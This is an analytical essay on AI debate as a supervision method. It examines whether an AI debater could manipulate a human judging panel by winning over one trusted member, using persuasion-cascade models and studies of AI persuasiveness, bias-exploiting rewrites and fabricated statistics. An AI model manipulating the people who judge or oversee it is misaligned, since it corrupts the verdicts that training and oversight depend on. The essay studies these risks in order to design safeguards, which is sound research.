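# Whether an AI debater can win over a judging panel through one persuadable member

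## What is the worry about panels that confer before judging an AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue opposing answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for people to judge unaided. Someone who would miss a flaw in an answer may still recognise it when a rival system points it out. "Debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish the two in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and the worry about panels concerns the kind with a judge.

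*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested debates with one judge at a time. A natural next step is a panel, meaning a group of people who give one joint verdict, particularly for questions of value, where one person's opinion is a weak basis for a verdict. But if the members talk before they vote, a persuasive debater may only have to convince one member whom the others trust, and she may then persuade the rest.

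### From question to reward

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript and decides who won. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now take them into account.

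The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter in any particular setting. If it holds, a misleading debater loses to an opponent who exposes the trick, so training favours honesty. They concede that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but answer that the opponent gains by pointing out the deceit.

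A debate needs a human judge when no rule can settle who won. The rules of Go determine the winner of a game, but no such rule settles "Should we interview Eve?", another of the 2018 paper's examples. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules to describe. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. A mistake that panels make regularly could then affect the outcome of debates that no panel read.

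### Questions without an answer key

An experimenter can mark a judge right or wrong about who the culprit is in a detective story. Nobody can do that when the question is whether a hospital should give a scarce treatment to younger patients first. Some parts of that question can be checked, such as whether the treatment works better in the young, but the final weighing cannot. Irving and Askell expect people to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even if they had all the relevant knowledge and as much time as they wanted to reflect.

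Because of this gap, debate research has mostly set value questions aside. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their experiment because a change in judges' beliefs would not show that they had judged any better. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, excluded value judgements from its 2025 sketch of a safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues had already noted that someone could believe debate works for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still be sceptical about complex moral questions. They also asked whether argument can move people off moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement, listed value-laden questions with biased judges as something still to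 test. UK AISI counts "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

### Why use a panel, and why let it talk

When there is no answer key, the verdict depends heavily on who judges. Whoever picks a single judge partly picks the verdict, because she brings her own values to it. If several judges are drawn by lot, nobody makes that choice, including the developer. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for people believing whatever they want to hear. But a small panel represents the public only roughly. If a fifth of the public holds some view, a random panel of five will include nobody who holds it about one time in three.

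Voting counts panel members' conclusions but leaves out their reasons, which discussion can bring out. A member who has spent years looking after an elderly parent, for example, may know something that neither debater mentioned and that the others would find decisive. Discussion may also add legitimacy, because people on the losing side may find a verdict easier to accept if someone heard their objection and answered it. How much either benefit matters in AI debate is unsettled. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as open problems both pooling the judgements of several raters and letting raters discuss before they rate. Its working assumption is that someone could in principle establish the quality of each AI output, which may not be true for questions of value.

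### The three links

Spelled out, the worry is a chain. The debater moves one member, that member moves others, and the verdict changes as a result.

This can fail at any step. The opposing debater may refute the argument before it persuades anyone, or the member may hold her view too firmly to change it. If she is persuaded, the rest of the panel may not value her opinion, or another member may argue back just as well. She may also persuade only one other member when the debater needed two. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. To use invented figures, if the debater has a one-in-two chance of persuading her, she then has a one-in-three chance of persuading anyone else, and there is a one-in-two chance that this is enough, the overall chance is one in twelve. However, a panel gives the debater more people to try. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of being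 persuadable on the point, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is, though the others may not listen to that member.

Debaters in the standard game cannot speak privately to a panel member, so a debater can target one only by putting into the transcript an argument that suits a certain kind of reader. That member may then sway the others when the panel confers, after the opponent has gone. If she repeats a weak argument in better words or forgets to mention the rebuttal, no debater is there to correct her. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie applies to statements an opponent can answer, so it gives no direct assurance about what panel members tell each other afterwards. This can happen without any debater planning it, because if transcripts that win over a respected member tend to win debates, training will reinforce whatever produced them.

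In a persuasion cascade, panel members who are already convinced bring round others, who then help bring round the next. Those who follow may believe what they heard (private acceptance) or may only be going along with it in front of the others (public compliance). The vote count is the same in both cases, but a remedy for compliance may do nothing about acceptance. A panel can also shift without a convinced member bringing the others round, because discussion can push a whole group further in the direction it already leaned.

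### Deciding the vote and swaying the voters

One member can affect a verdict in two ways. The first is by casting the pivotal vote, the vote that decides the outcome given how the others vote. Suppose Ana, Bo, Carla, Dev and Ines decide the hospital question by majority. Ana and Bo favour putting younger patients first, Carla and Dev oppose it, and Ines is undecided. A debater who persuades Ines wins 3–2, even if Ines has no influence on the other members.

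Now suppose that only Ana is in favour and the other four are against. Persuading Ines makes the vote 2–3, so the policy still fails. But Ines is a retired nurse, and Bo and Carla give her opinion of hospitals a lot of weight. If they follow her, the policy passes 4–1. The economists Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole call someone in her position an informational pivot, meaning a member credible enough that her endorsement changes other members' votes. She can have that effect even when her own vote isn't decisive. If the panel votes without conferring, persuading Ines still wins the evenly split case but not this one.

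The effect of persuading one member also depends on the voting rule. If the verdict must be unanimous, a debater who persuades one member can deadlock the panel but still needs all five to win.

### Four procedures

Four procedures could govern what happens between the transcript and the verdict.

| Procedure | What members do | Where it might break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Open deliberation | Discuss freely and state their positions before the verdict | Nowhere by design, though other members can argue back |
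| Independent voting | Decide alone, without hearing the others' views | At the second link, since no member can move another |
| Secret ballot | Talk if they wish, then vote so that no one sees how another votes | At the second link, where members would only have gone along |
| Facilitation | Talk under a neutral person or fixed procedure that governs who speaks, when and about what | At the second link, by limiting how early or how much one member speaks |

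A panel can use more than one of these four procedures. A secret ballot applies to the vote and facilitation applies to the discussion, so a panel can have both. Independent voting rules out discussion before that vote, but a panel can vote independently, discuss the debate, and then vote again. Carro and colleagues did something similar with their human judges. Each person recorded an answer alone after reading the debate, small groups then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part, and each person answered again. Without a record of the first answers, nobody could tell who changed their answer during the discussion.

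### When does persuasion become exploitation?

Debates are meant to change minds. Suppose a debater points out that "younger first" would turn away a parent of three in favour of a student who could safely wait a year. Ines, who had not thought of that, explains it to Bo and Carla. They think it over and agree, and the verdict flips. The vote tally would look the same if a clever turn of phrase had set off a cascade. Counting changed votes therefore cannot separate the two cases, and neither can measuring accuracy, because no right answer is available.

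An experimenter can check whether the verdict depends on things that should not matter by making the debaters swap sides. Suppose the policy wins when system A argues for it and B argues against it, but loses when they swap. A has then won both times, regardless of which side it argued. Irving and colleagues proposed a milder check, in which each debater speaks first in one of two debates, to cancel any advantage from speaking order. Swapping sides requires the experimenter to assign the answers, which debaters in the original game choose for themselves, and it reveals little if both debaters are copies of the same system. It also requires many panels, because a panel cannot hear a debate afresh and, where the public is evenly split, two random panels would disagree about half the time after reading the same transcript. The useful measure is how much more often verdicts flip after a swap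 than after a rerun with the sides unchanged.

The other check is to keep the arguments and reword them neutrally. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse experiment, using debates about detective stories. The researchers took plain AI-written debates and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 people judging alone, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure is weak evidence of how manipulative an ordinary debater would be. Some rewrites also changed the arguments. The long-winded versions added a supporting reason, and others added logical fallacies. The versions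 with heavy jargon came closest to changing only the wording, and their estimated effect of 7.2 points was not statistically significant on its own.

For a value question, exploitation means that the verdict changes more often than chance would explain when the debaters swap sides, or when someone restates the same reasons in plain language. This criterion is imperfect. System A might win from both sides because it found better reasons each time, which is skill and arguably not abuse, and only reading the transcripts would settle that. Both checks could also miss a prejudice that the whole panel shares. Irving and Askell warn that a judge who is happy to hear an ethical bias reinforced could make debates even more biased. Showing that the panel's discussion is to blame also requires a comparison with people who read the same two versions without conferring. If the plain-language version changes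 their verdicts just as often, the problem is in how individuals read the debate, and stopping the panel from conferring would not fix it.

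## Why would a persuader work on one member instead of the whole panel?

An argument only works on people who take the trouble to follow it. A persuader who needs three votes out of five could try to get every member to work through his argument, but some may refuse. He could instead get one member to work through it and rely on her approval to bring in the others. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) work out when the second plan is better for a sponsor who wants a group to approve a project, such as an executive who wants a board to back a merger. The sponsor has no opponent, so his case is a simpler starting point than an AI debate.

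### Looking, trusting and refusing

Each member will either gain an amount G from the project or lose an amount L, and at the start nobody knows which. Her starting probability of gaining is p. On a question of values, "gaining" could mean that she would endorse the policy after thinking it through, and "losing" that she would come to regret it. She can study the sponsor's evidence, which takes c in time and effort, and afterwards she knows for certain whether she gains.

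Suppose she decides alone. Refusing gives her nothing. Approving without looking gives her pG − (1 − p)L on average. Looking first, and approving only if she gains, gives her pG − c. Comparing these amounts produces three thresholds for p:

- Above c/G, she would rather look than refuse.
- Above L/(G + L), she would rather approve without looking than refuse.
- Above 1 − c/L, she would rather approve without looking than look. Looking protects her against a loss that has probability 1 − p, and by this point (1 − p)L is smaller than c.

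With G = L = 1 and c = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Caillaud and Tirole use these thresholds to sort members into types, whose names they adapted from a lobbying guide.

| Type | Starting probability of gaining | If asked to approve without looking | If offered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-core opponent | Below 0.2 | Refuses | Refuses without looking |
| Mellow opponent | 0.2 to 0.5 | Refuses | Looks, and approves if she gains |
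| Moderate ally | 0.5 to 0.8 | Approves | Looks, and approves if she gains |
| Champion | 0.8 or more | Approves | Approves without looking |

A sponsor facing one decision-maker shows her the evidence only if she is a mellow opponent. He withholds it from a moderate ally, who would like to see it but would approve without it.

When two members must both approve a project, the sponsor can have just one of them examine it. If that member approves, the other may then approve for that reason, without examining the project herself. This is the simplest persuasion cascade. It works if learning that the first member gains raises the second member's own probability of gaining to at least 0.5, which depends on how closely their interests are related. At one extreme, their benefits are nested, meaning that any project that benefits the harder-to-please member also benefits the other. At the opposite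 extreme, their benefits are independent, so one member's gain is no evidence about the other's.

On the hospital panel, Ana starts with a 0.6 probability of gaining from the project and Carla with 0.4. If their benefits are nested, then out of 100 possible projects, Ana gains from 60 and Carla gains from 40 of those 60. Once Ana has seen the evidence and approved, Carla's probability of gaining rises to 40/60, or 0.67, so she approves without seeing it. The sponsor shows the evidence to Ana alone and succeeds with probability 0.6. If their benefits are independent, Ana's approval leaves Carla's probability at 0.4, and Carla still refuses. The sponsor then has to show Carla the evidence while Ana approves without seeing it, and he succeeds with probability 0.4.

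Most pairs of people fall somewhere in between. Caillaud and Tirole treat their benefits as nested with probability ρ and independent otherwise. For Ana and Carla, the cascade starts to work once ρ reaches 0.375, and at that point the sponsor's chances jump from 0.4 to 0.6. So Carla can disagree with Ana about a good deal and still follow her. If their interests conflict, Ana's gain is a sign that Carla is less likely to benefit, so no cascade can start from Ana.

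Carla can reasonably follow Ana. She accepts a one-in-three risk of a project that harms her, and in return she avoids the effort of studying it. With these numbers, her average payoff is 0.2 whether she or Ana studies the project. Unlike followers in an information cascade, who vote in turn and copy earlier votes, she also knows that the person she follows has examined the evidence.

### Why the keenest member is a poor target

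A member who is too easy to win over can be useless for persuading the others. Suppose Ana starts at 0.85 instead of 0.6, with benefits still nested and Carla still at 0.4. The sponsor's chances fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Ana is now a champion, who would rather approve at once than spend 0.2 to avoid a loss that has a 15% chance of happening. Carla knows this, so she learns nothing from Ana's support, and the sponsor has to win Carla over directly.

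Even if Ana did look, her approval would raise Carla only to 0.4/0.85, or 0.47, which isn't enough to convince her. Ana gains from 85 projects in 100, so her approval rules out few of them. Different starting points show that each problem can occur without the other. If Carla starts at 0.45 and Ana at 0.85, Ana's approval would convince Carla if Ana had looked (0.45/0.85 is 0.53), but Ana doesn't look, so the sponsor's chances are 0.45. If Carla starts at 0.35 and Ana at 0.75, Ana does look, but her approval brings Carla only to 0.47, and the sponsor's chances are 0.35.

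Sceptics can be much more useful. Suppose Ana's probability of gaining starts at 0.25 and Carla's at 0.15, with benefits nested so that Ana gains whenever Carla does. Carla is now a hard-core opponent who wouldn't open the file if she were deciding alone, so a sponsor facing only her would have no chance. Ana is a mellow opponent and will read it. If she approves, Carla's probability of gaining rises to 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, and Carla approves too. The sponsor therefore succeeds with probability 0.25 instead of 0.

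A bigger panel can be easier to persuade, even when everyone must agree. With the same numbers, suppose half of a population is like Ana and half is like Carla. One person picked at random approves 12.5% of the time. A random pair includes at least one Ana 75% of the time, so if the other member always follows her, the pair approves 18.75% of the time. Caillaud and Tirole prove the general version of this result, which contradicts the common intuition that adding people with a veto favours the status quo.

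Under majority rule, a sponsor usually does better to approach someone other than the member with the pivotal vote. Suppose the five members of the hospital panel have nested benefits, and their initial probabilities of benefiting are 0.9 (Ana), 0.7 (Bo), 0.45 (Ines), 0.3 (Carla) and 0.1 (Dev). Three votes are enough, so Ines has the pivotal vote. If the sponsor shows her the evidence, he succeeds with probability 0.45. If he shows it to Bo instead, he succeeds with probability 0.7, because Bo's approval raises Ines's probability to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, and she follows. Ana is keener than Bo, but she is a champion and won't look at the evidence.

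Bo is what Caillaud and Tirole call the informational pivot, the most favourable member among those who will examine the evidence and whose approval would win over the pivotal voter. The useful target is therefore a credible moderate rather than the most pliable member, and she may even start out opposed. Their result for majority rule requires an additional assumption, one version of which is that everyone can see who has studied the evidence and that members speak openly before they vote. In that version, open deliberation doesn't hinder the sponsor, because Ines learns of Bo's approval through it.

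Conversation does stop one of the sponsor's tricks. Suppose two members both start at 0.4 and their interests coincide exactly. If one examines the evidence and the other follows, the sponsor succeeds with probability 0.4. He can do better by hiding who has seen the evidence. Half the time he shows it to nobody, and otherwise he shows it to one member picked at random. A member who hasn't seen it knows that her colleague may have, and at these odds that possibility is just enough to make her approve. The sponsor now succeeds with probability 0.7. But if the two members compare notes before voting, they find out when neither has seen the evidence, and the plan no longer works.

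Private talk among members does much less to weaken an ordinary cascade. Caillaud and Tirole find that the sponsor can do equally well when members are free to talk privately, because a member who has studied the evidence and found that she benefits now wants the same outcome he does. They admit that this finding is fragile, in particular because it assumes that studying the evidence leaves her with no doubts. A member who still had doubts might want a colleague to check her conclusion.

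### When a majority is all the persuader needs

A second reason to work on part of a panel, independent of any one member's credibility, is that the persuader may not need every vote. If five votes out of nine are enough, he can lose four and still win. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) studies how he can exploit this when he sends each member a private message, and what happens when the members share their messages.

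In their example, a company wants at least five of nine potential clients to adopt its software. The software is good with probability 1/3, and a client adopts it if he thinks the probability is at least 1/2. Before it knows whether the software is good, the company commits to a rule for what it will report to each client in either case. The clients know the rule and draw the correct conclusions from what they hear. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced this set-up, known as Bayesian persuasion, in 2011.

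If the software is good, the company reports "good" to every client. If it is bad, the company can still report "good" to some clients, but if it does so too often, clients will stop believing the report. Bad software is twice as likely as good software, so a client who hears "good" will consider the software at least as likely to be good as bad only if he would hear "good" at most half the time when the software is bad. With nine clients, the company can therefore mislead up to 4.5 of them on average when the software is bad.

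Its best plan is to use its allowance in batches of exactly five. When the software is bad, it picks five clients at random and misleads all of them 90% of the time, and misleads nobody the other 10%. It always succeeds when the software is good and succeeds 90% of the time when it is bad, so its overall chance of success is 14/15. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting majorities, requires independent errors, and the clients' errors here are far from independent.

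If all nine members share their messages, they all have the same information, so the company misleads either all nine or nobody. Nine is four more than it needs to mislead. With an allowance of 4.5, it can mislead all nine only half the time, and its overall chance drops to 2/3.

If the clients talk in four pairs, with one left over, the company's chance falls slightly, to 8/9. Two people who share everything reach the same decision, so the company misleads both members of a pair or neither. To mislead exactly five clients, it needs two pairs and the unpaired client, whom it can mislead only half the time. It has to use the rest of its allowance to mislead three pairs, which is six people, one more than it needs.

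When the nine clients sit in a circle and each shares with both neighbours, the company's chance surprisingly returns to 14/15, even though the clients share more than before. No two clients see the same three messages. If the software is bad, the company can report "good" to seven clients in a row. The five in the middle of that row see only "good" and adopt the software, while the other four each see at least one "bad" and know the truth. The company can therefore mislead exactly five people again.

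| Who shares messages | Number of links | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs, one client alone | 4 | 8/9 (89%) |
| One hub who shares with each of the others | 8 | 13/15 (87%) |
| A circle | 9 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everybody | 36 | 2/3 (67%) |

Partial sharing hurts the company when it forces clients into blocks that decide alike, and stops hurting it when the links cut across those blocks. Kerman and colleagues show that this pattern extends to much larger families of networks. For instance, joining separate groups that each talk only among themselves can raise the company's chances to what they would be if nobody talked. Every such gain hurts the clients, because a bad product more often reaches the number of adopters it needs.

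Kerman and colleagues prove that the company loses nothing by ignoring the hub. She sees every message, so a false pattern that fooled her would have to fool everyone around her too. In Caillaud and Tirole's *Consensus Building*, a member's endorsement is what moves people. Kerman and colleagues' clients pass on only the messages, never their opinions, so the hub has no endorsement to give. This explains the apparent contradiction between the two papers. On a real panel, a well-informed member could be both the hardest to mislead and the one whose opinion counts most.

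Kerman and colleagues let the company bind itself in advance to a rule for its reports, which is a generous assumption. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) shows that a persuader can do something similar without this commitment. Suppose he needs three votes out of five, and each member initially thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the facts favour him. If they do, he tells everyone so. If they don't, he lies to three members picked at random and tells the other two the truth. A member who hears that the facts favour him should now put the probability of that at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.53, so she votes for him and he wins every time. If he needed all five votes, he would have to tell everyone the same story whatever the facts, and nobody would learn anything from it.

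### What changes when every judge reads the same transcript

Both of these tricks need private messages, and a standard AI debate has none. Every panel member reads the same transcript, which in the software example would mean that everyone already has everyone else's messages. The persuader can then do no better than 2/3, however the members talk afterward, whether in pairs, in a circle or all together. So the finding that partial talk can help a persuader is no reason to stop an AI debate panel from conferring. It would be a reason if the developers divided a long debate among the members or let each member question the debaters alone.

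The 2/3 figure also assumes that members know the persuader's strategy and update their beliefs perfectly. Real people might do worse, and they might notice and remember different parts of the same text. Those differences would restore some of the variety that private messages create, although the debater would have less control over which member takes in what.

A shared transcript doesn't stop a persuader from targeting a majority if the members want different things. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) gives an example with three voters that also fits the hospital. Suppose a new rule will give priority to one of three groups: parents, carers, or the patients who have waited longest. Ana cares most about parents, Bo about carers and Ines about long waits. The rule is worth +1 to a member if her group gets priority and −1 if it doesn't, while rejecting it is worth −1/4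 to everyone. No member knows which group it will be, so each expects −1/3 from the rule and votes against it. If they knew which group it was, two of the three would still vote against it.

A persuader who knows the answer can nevertheless win every time by telling all of them the same true thing. He names one group that won't get priority. If he says it won't be parents, Bo and Ines each have an even chance of getting what they want. They expect 0 from the rule, which is better than −1/4, and they outvote Ana. Whichever group gets priority, there is always another that he can truthfully rule out. (He has to pick at random between the two he could name, so that his choice gives nothing else away.)

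Castiglioni and colleagues also compare how hard it is to compute the persuader's best strategy. An efficient method exists for private messages, but for public messages no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation in general, under the standard assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. That difficulty arises as the numbers of voters and possible situations grow, so it offers little protection to a panel of five, where a persuader could find the best strategy by brute force.

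Caillaud and Tirole's cascade can fail in an AI debate because the persuader no longer decides who sees the evidence. In the earlier example, Ana starts at 0.6 and Carla at 0.4, with nested benefits, so Ana's approval raises Carla to 0.67. Carla's expected payoff is 0.33 if she follows Ana, but 0.67 − 0.2, or 0.47, if she reads the transcript carefully first. The sponsor in the original model never gave her that choice. In an AI debate she has the transcript, so she reads it, and the persuader's chances fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

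His success with the hard-core opponent disappears. At 0.6, Carla would also want to read for herself, and the policy would then pass only in the 15% of cases where both gain. That is too small a chance for Ana to spend 0.2 on reading, so neither reads and both refuse. This calculation extends the model and isn't one of Caillaud and Tirole's results, but it fits their finding that members generally want more access to the evidence.

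The transcript gives less protection the harder it is to read. Carla follows Ana without checking only if Ana's approval makes Carla a champion, which means raising her to 0.8 when c = 0.2. If careful reading takes more effort, with c = 0.35, the threshold drops to 0.65. Carla, at 0.67, will then follow Ana if Ana has read the transcript carefully, and the persuader's chances are 0.6 again. AI debate is meant for questions that people find difficult, so careful reading may well take a lot of effort in the cases where developers most want to use debate.

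Caillaud and Tirole also assume that the evidence is true. Their sponsor can withhold it but can't use it to mislead anyone who studies it, whereas an AI debater might mislead a careful reader. Suppose the debater's arguments win Ana over in 40% of the cases where she ought to refuse, and Carla relies on Ana instead of reading the transcript. Ana now approves 76% of the time instead of 60%. Even allowing for the risk of deception, Carla puts her chance of gaining from a policy Ana approves at 0.4/0.76, or 0.53, so she still follows. The persuader does better than before, and 47% of the policies that pass now harm Carla. She would stop following if Ana fell for bad arguments more than half the time, but only if she knew that. People with little experience of a new AI system have no obvious way of knowing how often it fools a careful reader.

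### What a rival can and cannot fix

A rival debater could ruin the trick with the three patient groups by saying which group gets priority. Several papers on competing persuaders suggest that competition tends to bring out such information. In a model from *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), two competing persuaders are enough to give the listener the full benefit of what they know. If their interests coincide perfectly, however, the listener is hardly better off than with one persuader. In *Collective Sampling* (2023), persuaders who release information over time reveal more in total when there are more of them or when their interests are less aligned. The winner-takes-all reward in an AI debate makes the debaters' interests completely opposed, so the design looks right on this point.

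A rival can only expose what it knows, though. Most earlier work on competing persuaders assumes that they all observe the same truth. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) drops that assumption and shows that competition then reveals full information only under certain conditions. If neither debater has noticed a flaw in an argument, competition between them won't expose it.

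Full information also does not guarantee a result that the voters would welcome. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) models two rival politicians who present public evidence to the same voters. The politicians reveal everything in every equilibrium, yet a majority of voters can be worse off than if they had learned nothing.

In an invented example of this, two of three voters gain 1 each from a policy and the third loses 3, with each voter equally likely to be the loser. If nobody knows who will lose, each voter expects to lose 1/3 on average, so all three reject the policy. Once they know, the other two outvote the loser and the policy passes, which leaves each voter worse off on average. The harm comes from combining complete information with a majority vote, not from anything the debaters hid.

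These results concern facts that a persuader could hide, such as which patients get priority. A rival can expose such facts, but it can't settle how to weigh them. Two members who agree on everything in the transcript may still differ on how much a parent's life counts against a long wait, and one of them may defer to the other.

It is an open problem how a cascade works out when both debaters try to start one. Caillaud and Tirole list competing sponsors first among the questions they leave for others, and they expect the theory to be difficult. A rival might target its own credible moderate, someone who leans towards the proposal and whose change of mind would worry the proposal's supporters.

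Their sponsor also starts out knowing things that an AI debater wouldn't. He doesn't know whether a given member will gain, but he knows how likely she is to gain and how closely her interests match the others'. The members know this about each other too. Five strangers picked by lot start out knowing very little about one another, and a debater that has to finish its argument before they start talking may know even less. Caillaud and Tirole point out that members have a reason to hide how favourable they are, so the sponsor couldn't simply ask them. The member he relies on has to do the work of studying the evidence and can end up worse off than a less favourable colleague.

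## Can an AI debater identify and move a persuadable judge?

To win a panel through one member, a debater has to be good at changing minds, and it helps if it can also tailor an argument to a particular person, which is a separate ability. There is strong evidence that AI systems are good at changing minds in general. The evidence on tailoring is mixed, and most of it comes from private conversations with no opponent and no other readers.

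### Persuading people in general

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for around 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The shifts below are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

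| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a coached round and lost again, even though they had practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

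A panel's verdict depends on votes, so conversions matter more than average shifts in opinion. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Someone who started just below the midpoint needed only a small shift to count as a convert. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

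The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. AI debates often have word limits. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so its whole case was about as long as one of the AI's unrestricted replies. The AI's effect of about 13 points in the chat experiments probably overstates what a debater could achieve in so short a debate, even without a rival's rebuttal.

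When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading would not protect a panel that votes the same afternoon as the debate.

### Fitting the argument to one person

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. Each of 820 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and in some debates the opponent had personal information about them. Compared with debates between two people, GPT-4 with that information raised the odds that people would agree with it more afterwards by 81.7% (95% interval 26.3% to 161.4%). Without the information it raised them by 21.3%, which chance could explain. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.817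 by 1.213) suggests that personal information improved GPT-4's odds by about half, though this estimate is rough because each condition had only 150 debates. The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

By contrast, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) concluded from a much larger study that AI's persuasive power is likely to come more from extra training and better instructions than from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%.

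The "half" from GPT-4 and the "51%" from extra training aren't directly comparable, because the first is a change in odds and the second is a change in the size of a persuasive effect. The ranking in the larger study deserves more weight because it is based on more than 90 times as many people and on many models instead of one.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) also gives little evidence that tailoring helps on its own. A plain AI debater moved people's opinions by 0.78 points on the rating scale, and one that personalised its arguments moved them by 0.48. The margin of error on the personalised figure is almost as large as the figure, so the two may not differ. A debater that combined personalisation with fabricated statistics moved opinions the most.

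On this evidence, tailoring adds from nothing to a moderate amount to an already strong ability to persuade. A debater may not need to target anyone. A good general case will reach whichever member is open to it, including the credible moderate whose endorsement would bring in the others.

### Knowing whom to aim at

A debater can only fit its argument to a panel member it knows something about. In most experiments with human judges, the debaters knew nothing about the judges in advance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI models do when they are given a description of the judge. The researchers first found which side each of four models favoured on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They then described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own view and asked the model which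 side it would like to defend. In one case, the model put duty above retribution, and the judge was a vindictive person inclined to vigilante justice.

The models tended to choose the side that the judge described to them would like, so they do use information about a judge, including on questions of value. It is unclear whether this would win over a real person with that outlook, because a different AI judged the debates and was told to stay objective instead of playing the character. With that judge, the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed.

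Choosing a side to suit one known judge is also much easier than identifying the panel member most worth persuading. To do that, a debater would have to know who is undecided and whom the others will listen to. None of these experiments required an AI to work that out.

### What the rival and the shared transcript change

In a standard debate the judges only read, so a debater can't ask Ines, the retired nurse on the hospital panel, what is bothering her and then address it, as a chatbot could.

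The shared transcript can also make tailoring backfire. Suppose, with invented figures, that a passage about life on the wards makes Ines 10 percentage points more likely to vote the debater's way, but the other four find it beside the point and each becomes 3 points less likely to. If all five vote independently, the passage gains the debater 0.10 of a vote on average and loses it 0.12, so the debater should leave the passage out. But if Bo and Carla vote however Ines votes, the passage gains 0.30 and loses 0.06. Tailoring that would lose votes on a panel of independent members can therefore gain votes when other members follow the one it targets.

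The rival also reads the passage, and can rebut it or write something of its own for Ines. To see how much a rival helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge decides whether to believe it.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later experiments got better results by giving the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that human judges reached 88% accuracy in this set-up, and that making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. That result is encouraging, but on a question of value, the honest side has no hidden text to quote.

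Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to mark claims as true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them between rounds.

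| Judges' prior views | Accuracy with one-sided advice | Accuracy with debate | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 (not significant) |

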